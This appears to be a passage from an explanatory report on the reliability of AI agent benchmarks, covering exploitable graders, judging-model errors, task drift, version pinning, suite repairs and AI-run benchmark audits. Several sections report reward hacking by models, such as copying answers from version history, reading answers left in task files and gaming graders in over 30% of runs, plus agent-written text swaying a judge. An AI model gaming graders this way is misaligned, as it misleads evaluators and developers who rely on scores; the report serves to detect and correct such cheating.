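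*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which the team published the following month, covers ten suites. Their automated system, BenchJack, found 219 flaws and a working exploit for every suite, and the exploits got near-perfect scores on nine. BenchJack had to run each suite through the suite's official entry point and could use only information and actions available to a model in a real evaluation. These rules exclude exploits such as editing the grader beforehand, which could produce any score.

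The team also had BenchJack repeatedly attack and repair four of the suites. The share of tasks it could exploit fell from nearly all to less than 10%, and to zero for WebArena and OSWorld. These results cover only the exploits BenchJack could find, and a different attacker might find more.

A grader that resists deliberate cheating can still pass incomplete work. SWE-Marathon's developers searched for exploits when they built its graders, yet Yao and colleagues refuted 15 of its 28 passing attempts. They examined only two tasks, so this example doesn't establish a reliable rate.

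### Were published scores obtained this way?

The Berkeley agent was built to cheat, so its scores show how well an agent can score on a suite by cheating. To learn how the models on a leaderboard got their scores, evaluators need evidence from those models' own attempts.

Wang and colleagues report that IQuest-Coder copied about a quarter of its correct answers from SWE-bench's version history. If it would have failed all of those tasks without copying, its claimed score of 81.4% would have been about 61%. Models also copied answers in SWE-Bench Pro. METR found that o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gamed the grader in more than 30% of evaluation runs, and Buntz adds that the rate reached 100% on certain tasks where the model could see how its work would be scored.

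Other audits found lower rates. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a review of 500 passing attempts at 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol compared each attempt with the reference solution and the grader's output, and flagged 24 (4.8%) as reward hacking. The flagged attempts were concentrated in 10 tasks, and in 8 of them the agent had read an answer left in the task's files. If all the flags are correct, removing these passes would lower a score of 70% to 66.6%. The 4.8% rate depends on the accuracy of one judging model, but it is similar to the highest rate CAISI found in its own evaluations.

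The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Poolside, says that all four agent benchmarks the company used were open to reward hacking and that public leaderboards showed evidence of it. Poolside first removed the version history that contained answers, then checked its runs with a judging model and by hand, and found no significant reward hacking. This shows that a vulnerable suite can still give trustworthy scores after repairs, though Poolside was checking its own models and looked only for specific kinds of cheating.

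Rates from different audits aren't directly comparable because the audits count different things. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a suite of long engineering tasks, counts every deliberate attempt to exploit the grader, including those that were blocked or that the agent later undid. Its reviewers count an attempt only if the agent's commands show its purpose, and a person checks each finding. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) looks only at passes. It classifies a pass as reward hacking if there is evidence of a specific trick, of intent and of relevance to the grade, and puts other undeserved passes in a separate category.

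Weak tests may inflate scores more through unfinished work than through deliberate exploitation. Yao and colleagues refuted about a third of passes for unmet requirements of any kind, while the *K2-Horizon* review flagged about a twentieth for cheating. The comparison is rough because the suites and models differ.

### When the grader is a language model

A judging model needs the same tests as any other grader, plus extra ones, because it can give different verdicts on the same answer or react to wording. Zhang and colleagues tested the judge used in MCP-Atlas, a suite of 500 tool-use tasks. The judge compares an agent's answer with a list of facts and is supposed to accept numbers within 5% of the correct value.

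| Input | Correct result | Tasks with a wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| The listed facts, word for word | Accept | 25 |
| A correct paraphrase | Accept | 47 |
| Numbers that are 4% off | Accept | 100 |
| Numbers that are 6% off | Reject | 40 |
| The same input twice | Same verdict both times | 72 |

The 72 verdicts changed even though the researchers had set the judge's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. If such changes are equally likely in either direction, they partly cancel out across the suite. Two gradings of the same answers would then typically differ by about √72, or 8.5 tasks (1.7 percentage points). Grading several times and averaging would reduce this noise, but it wouldn't help with the paraphrases if the judge consistently rejects them.

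Evaluators often validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with people's, and simple agreement can be misleading. Suppose people consider 90% of a sample of answers correct. A judge that accepts everything agrees with them 90% of the time, although it never catches a wrong answer. Cohen's kappa, the measure that Zhang and colleagues use for their own graders, corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

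Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side gives a "pass". κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the judge that accepts everything, because *p*ₒ and *p*ₑ are both 0.9 for that judge.

Even kappa combines the two kinds of error, while the formula for score errors requires *u* and *s* separately, so the sample has to include enough wrong answers. By the calculation used earlier for transcripts, if the judge rejects all of 59 random wrong answers, evaluators can rule out an acceptance rate of 5% or more. That result is weak evidence about how the judge treats answers from a model with a different style, so anyone comparing models should check the judge on wrong answers from each one.

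A judge also reads text that the agent wrote, and that text might influence its verdict regardless of whether the task is done. Wang and colleagues include this among their eight types of flaw. Where possible, grading what the agent changed is safer than grading what it wrote about the change. For example, an evaluator can check the database to see whether a booking was cancelled instead of relying on the agent's claim that it cancelled it.

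## What has to be frozen, and how is a suite repaired after release?

A grader can pass every check before release and still give wrong scores a year later. Suppose the grader for the web-server task installs a testing library each time it runs. If a new release of that library renames a function, the grader crashes and every agent fails, although nobody has edited the task. This is task drift, a change in a task after release because a package, website or service it depends on has changed. The usual defence is version pinning, fixing and recording the exact version of everything that can affect a score.

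### What can change while the name stays the same

| What can change | How to pin it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Container image | Image digest, a code calculated from the image's contents | Anything the container downloads after it starts |
| Packages | Lock file with the exact version of every package | Packages can disappear from the public index |
| Websites | Saved copies of the pages | Live search, logins, current prices |
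| Task text | Commit, the identifier of one saved state of the files | Solutions that people publish later |
| Grader code | Commit | Outside services the grader calls |
| Judging model | Dated model name | The provider can serve it differently or retire it |
| Scaffold | Commit or release number | Commercial scaffolds that update themselves |
| Tested model | Dated model name, or a saved copy of an open model | The provider's changes, and chance |
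| Hardware | Processor count and memory | Load on the machines, network speed |
| Time limit | A fixed number of minutes | How much an agent gets done per minute |

A suite needs to identify each image by its digest, because the image's publisher can put new contents under the same name. Any change to the contents produces a different digest.

The instructions in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a suite of research-level mathematics problems, pin eight software packages to exact versions, such as sympy 1.13.3, but describe the hardware only as typical for 2025. Because each answer has to run within 30 seconds, a correct answer could fail on a slow machine.

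Random variation between runs can't be frozen, so evaluators can only average over repeated runs. Bjarnason and colleagues found that single-run scores had a standard deviation above 1.5 percentage points even at temperature 0.

### Drift in OSWorld

Zhu and colleagues found in 2025 that website changes had broken 13 of the 46 OSWorld browser tasks they examined. They reported that the broken tasks lowered one agent's score on the 46 by 28 percentage points. Since 13 is 28% of 46, the agent could have lost that much only if it would otherwise have passed all 13. An agent that would have passed half of them would have lost about 14 points.

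Saved copies of the websites would have prevented this. They would also have changed the test, because an agent working on saved pages never has to deal with a redesigned site or a search engine that blocks it.

### From Terminal-Bench 2.0 to 2.1

Before Terminal-Bench 2.0 was released, people and AI models reviewed its tasks, and the developers tested them for exploits. Within months of release, its issue trackers held more than 50 open reports of faulty tasks. Buchanan and colleagues combined these reports with their own audit and repaired 28 of the 89 tasks. Their audit was the first to identify 14 of those 28 as faulty.

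The faults fall into three groups, and eight tasks belong to two of them:

- In 16 tasks (57%), the instruction and the grader disagreed.
- In 12 tasks (43%), something the task depended on had changed since release.
- In 8 tasks (29%), the environment was at fault, usually because it allowed too little memory or time.

Repairing a task makes it fairer but doesn't necessarily make it easier. In a task called query-optimize, the grader required the agent to leave a database file byte-for-byte identical, but the instruction didn't mention this. After Buchanan and colleagues added the requirement to the instruction and extended the time limit, the pass rate went from 50.0% to 43.3%, a difference that could be chance.

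They could instead have removed the check. The AI company Z.ai had already published a corrected version of the suite, in which it usually edited the instruction to match the tests. Buchanan and colleagues more often changed the tests to accept any correct solution, arguing that telling an agent what the grader expects gives away part of the answer. They also left out changes Z.ai had made for one scaffold, such as a note in five tasks telling the agent not to open images or PDFs directly, which could hold back a model that can read them.

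The published pass rates for each task show which repairs mattered:

| Fault | Tasks | Average change in pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and grader disagree, with or without another fault | 16 | +25 points |
| Environment fault only | 4 | +5 points |
| Drift only | 8 | −5 points |

Five tasks account for most of the change. On one of them, polyglot-c-py, the pass rate rose from 5% to 80% when only the tests changed, so the grader had been rejecting valid solutions.

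The fall on drifted tasks is surprising because drift had lowered scores in OSWorld, but drift can also make a grader too lenient. In the task overfull-hbox, a broken build left the grader without the correct answer to compare against, and it accepted wrong outputs. After the repair, the pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7%. On four other drifted tasks, Buchanan and colleagues changed only the reference solution, which agents never see, so any change in the pass rate is probably due to chance. Agents had passed three of those four in more than half of their attempts, so a broken reference solution doesn't prove that a task has become impossible.

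### How the repair workflow operates

Buchanan and colleagues gave much of the work to three AI agents. The first collects the task's files, transcripts of earlier attempts and reports from users. The second assigns each task a fault category, or none, and drafts a repair, using criteria based partly on the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. The third reruns the reference solution and looks for reasons the proposed category or repair might be wrong. The agents can only propose changes, and a maintainer decides which to accept.

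Buchanan and colleagues added the last agent because the audit alone had missed drift in trial runs. When they had several cheaper models audit all 89 tasks, the models agreed moderately well on which tasks were faulty (κ of 0.55 to 0.77) but poorly on which had drifted (0.21 to 0.41). This makes sense, because a drifted task's files can look correct, and the fault may appear only when someone runs the task. They therefore rely on rerunning the reference solution to detect drift. This misses drift that affects only other solutions, such as those that need a package the reference solution doesn't use.

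The workflow flagged 35 tasks, of which 20 needed repair, and missed 8 other tasks that were repaired. Measured against the final list of repairs, its precision was 57.1% and its recall was 71.4%. Because the workflow helped to produce that list, these percentages don't measure how well it would find faults independently.

A better test used 34 tasks chosen at random during the development of Harbor-Index, a suite assembled from many other benchmarks. Its developers reviewed all 34 by hand, including those the workflow had passed. They confirmed 12 of the workflow's 14 flags, a precision of 86%. They also found faults it had missed, including a wrong reference answer, a question with two plausible answers, and two bugs in shared grading code that affected 13 tasks.

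### What the repairs did to the scores

Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions. Changes in pass rate on the 28 tasks added about 4 percentage points to the agents' average score on the whole suite. Individual scores moved by up to 12 points.

The two rankings have a correlation of 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order, with a 95% interval from 0.881 to 0.979. No agent moved by more than three places. Some agreement is expected, because the two versions share 61 unchanged tasks and the agents range from weak to very strong. The order of closely matched agents did change, and Claude Code with Opus 4.6, for example, rose three places.

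Z.ai had found a similar effect from repairing only the environment, which raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. One repair installed a system utility whose absence had crashed Claude Code.

### Setting limits on time and memory

Even after the repairs, the time limit strongly affected the results. Claude Code ran out of time in 68% of its failed attempts, compared with 18% for Google's Gemini CLI. Buchanan and colleagues then extended the limits by up to 32 times. With GPT-5.4 mini, the Codex scaffold's lead over Terminus-2, the suite's own scaffold, shrank from 30 points to 5, so most of Codex's advantage had been speed.

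More time didn't help every model equally. The smaller open models still left many tasks unsolved. Given enough time, GLM 5.1 solved 8 more tasks on version 2.1 than on 2.0 and overtook GPT-5.4, whose result barely changed. The ranking of these two models therefore depended on the suite version.

For tasks whose limits were too tight, Buchanan and colleagues generally allowed at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the grader needed. The factor is arbitrary, but it's the same for every task and anyone can check it. Generous limits can also lead to high token use. Terminal-Bench reports that with eight hours per task in Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run and Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. Readers can't see that difference unless the token count is reported with the score.

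Anthropic recommends that developers specify both the memory guaranteed to each task's container and a higher limit at which the system kills it. The gap between them keeps a momentary spike from ending the attempt. Based on the tests described earlier, Anthropic considers a limit of three times the guaranteed amount reasonable for Terminal-Bench 2.0. Other suites may need a different multiple. On 227 problems from SWE-bench, where memory matters less, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 percentage points.

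Evaluators can't fully control the rest of the infrastructure. Anthropic noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because the model responded more slowly in busy periods, but it hasn't measured the effect. A company can reserve hardware for its own evaluations, but outside evaluators usually depend on a shared service. Infrastructure failures can be much more common than in Anthropic's tests. Buchanan and colleagues had to discard about 27% of the original attempts because of infrastructure errors before analysing why agents failed.

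Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 percentage points unless the setups are documented and match. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists Claude Fable 5 with Claude Code at 83.8% and GPT-5.5 with Codex at 83.2%. The 0.6-point gap is too small to rank the two agents.

### Version numbers

Readers should be able to tell from a version number whether two scores come from the same test. Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning* describes a scheme for the library's more than 200 tasks, in which each task starts at version 1-A. The number goes up when a change, such as a new prompt or a scoring correction, could affect a model's score. The letter advances when a change could break the commands people use to run the task.

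The machine-learning suite MLE-bench shows why the version number matters. According to Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time*, version 3-A of 19 February 2026 dropped a whale-recognition competition that was no longer available. A week later, version 4-B raised the time limit per sample to 6 minutes. Someone who tests GPT-4o on 3-A and GPT-5 on 4-B can't tell whether a higher score comes from the model or the extra time. They can rerun GPT-4o on 4-B, or install 3-A and test GPT-5 on it.

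Inspect Evals' *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task* explains how to install an old version of a task. In its example, GPT-4o wins a medal in 31.8% of competitions on version 4-B and 18.2% on 3-A. The guide says less time should lower the score, though it warns about noise. The standard errors are 9.9 and 8.2 percentage points, so the 13.6-point difference could easily be chance.

The guide also says that results with the same task number are comparable, which is true only if everything outside the task matches too. For example, in October 2026 Inspect stopped moving a prompt's text after its images, which could affect scores without any edit to a task. Inspect's logs record package versions, so a reader can check for such differences. Drift is harder to notice because nobody edits anything, so nobody raises the task number.

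The library's overall version number is a poor guide to whether scores are comparable. Inspect Evals' *Versioning and Changelog Policy* treats corrections to scorers as "patch" releases, the smallest kind, so a team that installs patches automatically could change its scores without realising it.

Terminal-Bench adopted a scheme with version 4.0 that tells users what to do with old results:

| Number that goes up | Typical change | What to do with old results |
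|---|---|---|
| First | New tasks, instructions, tools or limits | Run the agents again |
| Second | A correction to the grader | Grade the saved work again |
| Third | Documentation, or pinning a dependency | Keep them |

Under these rules, version 2.1 would have been 3.0, because 17 of the 28 repairs changed the instruction, the environment or the limits. Regrading also requires the files each agent left behind, so evaluators need to save those as well as the messages. Evaluators can safely keep old results after pinning a dependency only if the pinned version behaves like the one the agents used. If the package had already changed before it was pinned, the old results are for a slightly different task.

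### What corrections do to trends

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Version 2, released on 12 June after a human review, corrected 135 problems and removed 12, a total of 147 of the original 350 (42%). If a third of the problems had unusable answers, a perfect mathematician would have scored only about 67% on the first version.

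backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch AI's posts, reports that scores rose across the board on version 2 and rankings stayed broadly similar. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced that the new version "shows a significant increase in AI math capabilities". That wording is easy to misread, because a model that scores higher on version 2 than on version 1 hasn't improved. A chart that joined old models' version 1 scores to new models' version 2 scores would exaggerate progress. Epoch AI has kept version 1 available and calculated version 2 scores for a selection of older models, so those models can be compared fairly with newer ones.

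METR's estimates changed more unevenly when METR (2026) moved to Time Horizon 1.1 in January. Besides the removals and corrections described earlier, it added 73 tasks and switched from its own evaluation harness, Vivaria, to Inspect. To separate the effects, METR ran five models on the old tasks with both harnesses. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria, but the three models that METR tested with both harnesses on the new suite had very similar time horizons. METR concluded that most of the change came from the new tasks and from chance.

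| Model | Old estimate | New estimate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

The GPT-4 estimates fell and those for recent models rose, so progress since 2023 looked faster, with a doubling time of 131 days instead of 165. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because some were no longer available and others would have needed a different scaffold. Its trend since 2019 therefore combines old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new estimates for later models.

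In March, METR corrected a mistake in its statistics, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Its model of how success depends on task length can be written as

success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR (2026) explains that a penalty in the old calculation made the curves slightly too flat.

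The mistake flattened the curve, which made strong models look stronger and weak ones weaker. Suppose an agent passes 90% of one-hour tasks. With β = 1, its horizon is 9 hours. With β = 0.9, the curve takes longer to fall to 50%, and the horizon becomes 11.5 hours. For a weak agent that passes only 10% of one-hour tasks, the same change shortens the horizon from about 6.7 minutes to 5.2. METR could correct the mistake by recalculating from saved results, without rerunning any model.

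Repairing graders that reject correct answers on a few short tasks could lower a model's estimated horizon, even though the model would pass more tasks. In the same analysis, METR changed all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, and the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, and removing them makes it steeper.

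The ARC Prize Foundation changed the scoring and content of ARC-AGI-3 on 14 April 2026, less than three weeks after releasing the suite. *Workspace Optimization* and *OPINE-World* describe the change. The foundation still squares the ratio of human moves to the agent's moves, but it now takes the human figure from the median player instead of the second-best. It also raised the maximum score for a level from 1.00 to 1.15, which rewards agents that need fewer moves than the median player.

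Suppose the second-best player needed 20 moves for a level, the median player 30 and an agent 40. Changing the baseline from the second-best player to the median raises the agent's score for that level from (20/40)² = 25% to (30/40)² = 56%, although the agent played the same game. Anyone with the saved move counts can convert such a score. But the foundation also republished 15 games in new versions, and old attempts at those can't simply be converted. *Workspace Optimization* (2026) notes that one game, CN04, went from five levels to six while the total number of human moves hardly changed, so a summary figure wouldn't have shown the difference.

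*OPINE-World* (2026) leaves two other systems, TELL and a-evolve, out of its main comparison because their results came from different game versions and a different maximum score. The foundation's public scorecards make it possible to check such details because they include a code for each game version, the human figures and the agent's move counts.

### Freezing or repairing

Freezing a suite makes results repeatable, but it also preserves its faults. A frozen Terminal-Bench 2.0 would still reject most correct answers to the polyglot-c-py task. A suite whose tasks use live websites or unpinned packages can change even if nobody edits it.

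The longer a suite stays the same, the more likely models are to have trained on it or on something similar. *ARC-AGI-3* gives an example involving the foundation's earlier puzzles, which represent colours as numbers. Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct numbering in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the suite nor the numbering. The foundation takes this as strong evidence that the model's training data included a lot of ARC material. This doesn't show that the model had seen the private test, because the public puzzles use the same numbering. The foundation worries that a developer could generate millions of similar puzzles and train on them, which would help even on private ones.

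It can be hard to tell contamination from ability. METR tested its suite by leaving out the roughly 15% of tasks that are public. Most models' time horizons changed by only 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from about 12 hours to just over 7. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR considers the high scores legitimate because the model also does well on similar tasks elsewhere. So a handful of tasks can apparently move an estimate that much without contamination.

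Continuous repair lets maintainers remove tasks that have stopped being useful. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench dropped eight tasks: two that all the latest models always solved, two with public solutions, two that models refused, and two with unresolved faults. But removing solved tasks lowers scores. If maintainers removed two tasks that an agent had passed, its score could fall from 50% (37 of 74) to 48.6% (35 of 72).

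Scores on a repaired suite can be compared with earlier results only if someone reruns the old agents, which nobody can do once their models are retired. Converting the old scores with a formula is a poor substitute. The line that Buchanan and colleagues fitted to their 19 agents predicts that an agent with 50% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 would score 54.1% on 2.1, but Claude Code with Opus 4.6 scored over 7 points above the line's prediction for it.

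Evaluators can get most of the benefits of both approaches by freezing each release, making repairs only in the next one and keeping old releases available. They should rerun several older agents on each new release while their models are still available. It also helps to change one thing at a time, or to measure each change separately, as METR did with its two harnesses.

This matters for safety commitments too, such as the earlier example of promising to strengthen safeguards once an agent solves half of a suite. If repairs shifted scores as they did on Terminal-Bench, an agent that scored 48% on the old version would score about 52% on the new one, with no change in its ability. The commitment therefore has to specify the version and what happens if later repairs show that the old score was too low.

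## How reliable are AI systems as auditors of benchmarks?

AI agents already do much of the work of finding faults described so far. They drafted repairs for Terminal-Bench, investigated flagged SWE-Bench Pro tasks for OpenAI and read grader code for the Veritas team. In all three projects, people or test runs had to confirm what the agents reported. Zhang and colleagues concluded that their agent "errs toward severity, not fabrication", meaning it exaggerates real problems more than it invents false ones. The amount of checking an auditor needs depends on its precision and its recall (also called sensitivity).

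### How Auto Benchmark Audit works

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto Benchmark Audit (ABA), a system released in May by a team from Duke University, Stanford University and the company Together AI. One agent downloads a benchmark's code, data and paper, then writes and runs a script that lists where each task's instruction, reference solution, environment and grader are stored. A second agent, the auditor, starts a fresh session for each task, opens those files and compares them. Both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7.

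The auditor assigns each fault to the instruction, the environment or the grader. To rate its severity, it imagines giving the instruction alone to five competent developers:

- 0 (none): most would produce a solution that the grader accepts, or would fail only because the work is hard.
- 1 (minor): they could work out what the grader wants, but only with deliberate effort, such as searching the documentation.
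- 2 (major): the instruction lacks something that no expertise can supply, or the grader checks something different from what the instruction asks.

In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent has to set up a virtual machine that accepts key presses from other programs. The grader connects through a file with a specific name that the instruction never mentions. The auditor rated this as a major fault, and a human reviewer agreed.

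Major faults also include graders that accept wrong answers, so the share of tasks with major faults mixes both kinds of scoring error and can't be used as either *u* or *s* in the formula for score errors.

ABA has two modes. In static mode, the auditor reads only the task files. In trajectory mode, it also reads transcripts of earlier attempts and the grader's output.

### What it flagged

Wang and colleagues ran static mode on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were cited in at least two of five recent model releases, and the others came from the 2025 NeurIPS conference. For large benchmarks, they audited a sample, often 200 tasks. Auditing a task cost about $0.60 on average, which would put the total at around $20,000.

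The auditor reported a major fault in 8,819 tasks (25.7%) and only minor faults in another 15.1%.

| Field | Benchmarks | Tasks audited | Tasks with a major flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and alignment | 22 | 3,900 | 42.2% |
| Medical | 17 | 4,014 | 41.5% |
| Professional work | 8 | 1,160 | 38.4% |
| Science | 15 | 3,233 | 25.7% |
| Multimodal | 37 | 8,330 | 24.7% |
| Agents and tool use | 23 | 3,337 | 20.6% |
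| Retrieval | 8 | 2,210 | 17.1% |
| Coding | 24 | 5,041 | 14.1% |
| Mathematics | 14 | 3,060 | 13.2% |

The overall rate of major flags for safety and alignment is 42.2%, but rates vary widely among the field's 22 benchmarks, with a median of about 27%. The auditor gave major flags to 488 of the 516 tasks in BenchmarkCards, PrefCleanBench and SeCodePLT combined, but to only 8 of the 110 in OS-Harm.

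When an auditor flags nearly every task in a benchmark, the cause is probably something the tasks share, such as the grader. If the flags are correct, one repair might fix every task, but they may also all repeat a single error by the auditor about how the grader works.

### How many of the flags are right?

The team measured precision by reviewing a sample of findings by hand. Strict precision counts only findings that the reviewer fully accepted, and partial precision also includes those accepted in part.

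| Sample | Findings | Strict precision | Partial precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major, static mode, 12 benchmarks | 56 | 73% | 91% |
| Minor, static mode, same benchmarks | 30 | 63% | 83% |
| Major, trajectory mode, SWE-bench Verified | 25 | 92% | 96% |

(An appendix gives 54 major findings instead of 56, but no whole number out of 54 rounds to 73%.) The strict figures are in the same range as the 57% and 86% that Buchanan and colleagues measured for their Terminal-Bench workflow.

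If 73% of the major flags are right, the share of tasks with a real major fault falls from 25.7% to

0.73 × 25.7% = 18.8%

With the partial precision of 91%, the corrected share would be 23.4%. Both corrections are rough, partly because the sample is small. With 41 of 56 findings correct, the 95% interval for precision is about 60% to 83%, which gives a corrected share between 16% and 21%.

The reviewers also judged individual findings, whereas the 25.7% counts tasks, and a task with a major flag has 1.6 major findings on average. If each finding independently has a 73% chance of being right, a task with two has a 93% chance of containing at least one real fault, so the correction would be too large.

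None of the 12 reviewed benchmarks tests safety or medicine, the two fields with the highest rates. The 11 that appear in the paper's inventory of audited benchmarks account for only about 5% of the tasks with major flags. Precision may be quite different on other benchmarks, and the 42.2% rate for safety benchmarks has not been checked manually.

### How many faults does it miss?

The best test of recall comes from Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose maintainers had proposed repairs to 22 tasks without seeing ABA's findings. Wang and colleagues excluded four tasks where the maintainers had changed only the resource limits or the reference solution, and counted 21 faults in the rest. In trajectory mode, ABA found 14 of the 21 (66.7%), or 17 (81.0%) if partial matches count. ABA found nothing in the four excluded tasks, and if each counts as one missed fault, recall without partial matches drops to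 56% (14 of 25).

The misses included a hidden requirement in query-optimize that the agent leave the database file unchanged, and a set of leftover files that let agents cheat. ABA also flagged 11 tasks that the maintainers hadn't touched. The team reviewed the 11 findings on seven of these tasks by hand and fully accepted eight of them, so the maintainers had missed real faults too.

Static mode, which produced the 25.7%, probably misses more. It gave major flags to only 5 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks, although Buchanan and colleagues later repaired 28 of them. On SWE-bench Verified, it gave major flags to 21 of 500 tasks, while OpenAI's engineers found faults in 82 of just 138 tasks.

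On benchmarks audited in both static and trajectory modes, static mode also gave a major rating to an average of 53% of the major issues that trajectory mode had identified, with a range of 29% to 63%. Static mode therefore missed or downgraded almost half of these issues on average, though Wang and colleagues present the result as a sign that the mode is robust. Some of the gap is unavoidable, because a fault such as task drift may appear only at run time.

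Recall has to enter the correction as well, because removing false alarms doesn't add back the missed faults:

true share = flagged share × precision / recall

Adjusting for both 73% precision and 66.7% recall gives an estimate of 28%, slightly above the published 25.7%. This estimate is no more trustworthy than the 18.8%, because the recall figure comes from only one suite, in the other mode and with an older model (Claude Opus 4.6). The true share of faulty tasks could be lower or higher than the published figure.

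For SWE-Bench Pro, the count depends heavily on the procedure. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which describes a repaired version of the suite, reports two more AI audits. In one, an agent compared each instruction with the tests and the reference solution, and a person reviewed its flags. In the other, a judging model read failed attempts and attributed each failure to either the tested model or the task.

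| Procedure | Tasks counted | Share of 731 |
|---|---|---|
| ABA static mode, major flags | 85 | 11.6% |
| ABA static mode, major or minor flags | up to 227 | 31.1% |
| OpenAI's agents, with a researcher deciding | 200 | 27.4% |
| OpenAI's five engineers per task | 249 | 34.1% |
| The two audits for version 2 | 200 | 27.4% |
| Tasks repaired or removed in version 2 | 480 | 66% |

The two counts of 200 match by coincidence and may cover different tasks. Version 2 changed 480 tasks, at least 280 of which its AI audits had not flagged. Some of those changes may have been minor, so the audits didn't necessarily miss 280 serious faults.

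### Why scores rise when flagged tasks are dropped

Wang and colleagues report that dropping the flagged tasks raises average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 (apparently percentage points). They take this as evidence that faulty tasks distort the scores. But dropping any tasks that models tend to fail has the same effect. If an agent's score is *p*, and it passes a share *q* of the dropped tasks, which make up a share *f* of the suite, its score rises by

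*f*(*p* − *q*) / (1 − *f*)

Suppose an agent passes 80 of 100 tasks, including 8 of the 20 that an auditor flags. Removing the flagged tasks raises its score from 80% to 90% (72 of 80), whether those tasks are broken or merely difficult.

The team tested one version of this objection, that the auditor in trajectory mode flags tasks because it can see that the agent failed them. They sorted the tasks by whether the agent passed and whether the auditor gave a major flag. If the objection were right, the extra flags in trajectory mode would fall almost entirely on failed tasks. But on most benchmarks, the share of tasks that the agent passed and the auditor flagged was at least roughly as large in trajectory mode as in static mode, where the auditor can't see the outcome.

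This is reasonable evidence that the auditor doesn't simply copy the result. The auditor may still mistake difficulty for a fault, which it could do from the task files alone. The test also covers only major flags, while the increases of almost 10 points come from dropping tasks with minor flags as well. By ABA's definition, a competent developer can work around a minor fault, so some of those tasks may measure a real skill. Dropping only the tasks with major flags has about half the effect. The top agent on SWE-bench Verified goes from 79.2% to 84.1%, compared with 90.8% when tasks with minor flags are dropped too.

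Repairing the flagged tasks and rerunning the agents would be a better test, because an agent still has to solve a repaired task to get credit for it. When Buchanan and colleagues did this for Terminal-Bench, the average score rose by about 4 points. They tested different agents, but the comparison suggests that dropping flagged tasks exaggerates the effect of the faults.

### BenchGuard and its two scientific benchmarks

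*Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes BenchGuard, a simpler system that Tu, Wang and colleagues introduced in April. It puts a task's instruction, reference solution, grader and environment settings into one prompt and asks a model to look for contradictions between them, rather than letting an agent explore the files. The model must merge findings that a single repair would fix and rate its confidence in each finding. An evaluator can also include a program that an agent wrote for the task, which may reveal a second reasonable reading of the instruction.

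The first benchmark was ScienceAgentBench, which has 102 data-analysis tasks. Nine subject experts had helped review it, but BenchGuard found 12 faults that the benchmark's creators confirmed. In one task, the instruction named a different data file from the one the reference solution used. In another, the instruction specified drugs in the chemical notation SMILES, while the grader checked for their ordinary names. *D3-Gym* (2026) reports that the creators revised nine instructions and corrected the reference program or result for three other tasks. Scores mostly changed by only one or two tasks.

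These 12 faults are good evidence that BenchGuard finds real problems, but they can't measure its recall, because any fault it missed isn't on the list. ABA later found 10 of the 12, which mostly shows that two AI auditors agree.

BIXBench, a bioinformatics suite, provides a more independent test. Experts had reviewed 50 of its tasks and revised 17. Tu and colleagues divided those revisions into 24 faults and ran BenchGuard with five models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Wang and colleagues later ran ABA on the same tasks.

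| Auditor | Exact matches (of 24) | Exact or partial matches |
|---|---|---|
| BenchGuard, Claude Opus 4.6 (the best single model) | 13 | 19 |
| ABA, Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 19 |
| BenchGuard, at least one of five models | 20 | 23 |
| BenchGuard, at least three of five models | 11 | 21 |

Of the 24 faults, 21 are gaps in the instruction and three are errors in the reference answer. None is in the grader, so these results provide little evidence of how well either system catches a broken grader.

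The number of matches also depends on which model judges whether a finding describes the same fault as an expert's revision. The experiment used Gemini 3.0 Flash, which was also one of the five auditors. The number of exact matches fell from 20 to 19 with GPT-5.4 as judge, and to 17 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The team checked the 20 by hand and found no mistakes. Some team members work at Phylo, the company that published the revised tasks, although according to the paper the experts worked independently of BenchGuard.

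Running all five models on the 50 tasks cost $14.38 and took less than 12 minutes. The models produced 383 findings, of which 272 matched none of the experts' revisions. The team sorted through these 272 in under an hour and judged 24 to be strong possible inconsistencies. Those 24 described only five possible faults, such as a grader that deletes the minus sign from an answer. The team calls them possible because nobody outside it has confirmed them. An audit with this many unmatched findings is still useful if someone is available to sort them.

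### When auditors share a blind spot

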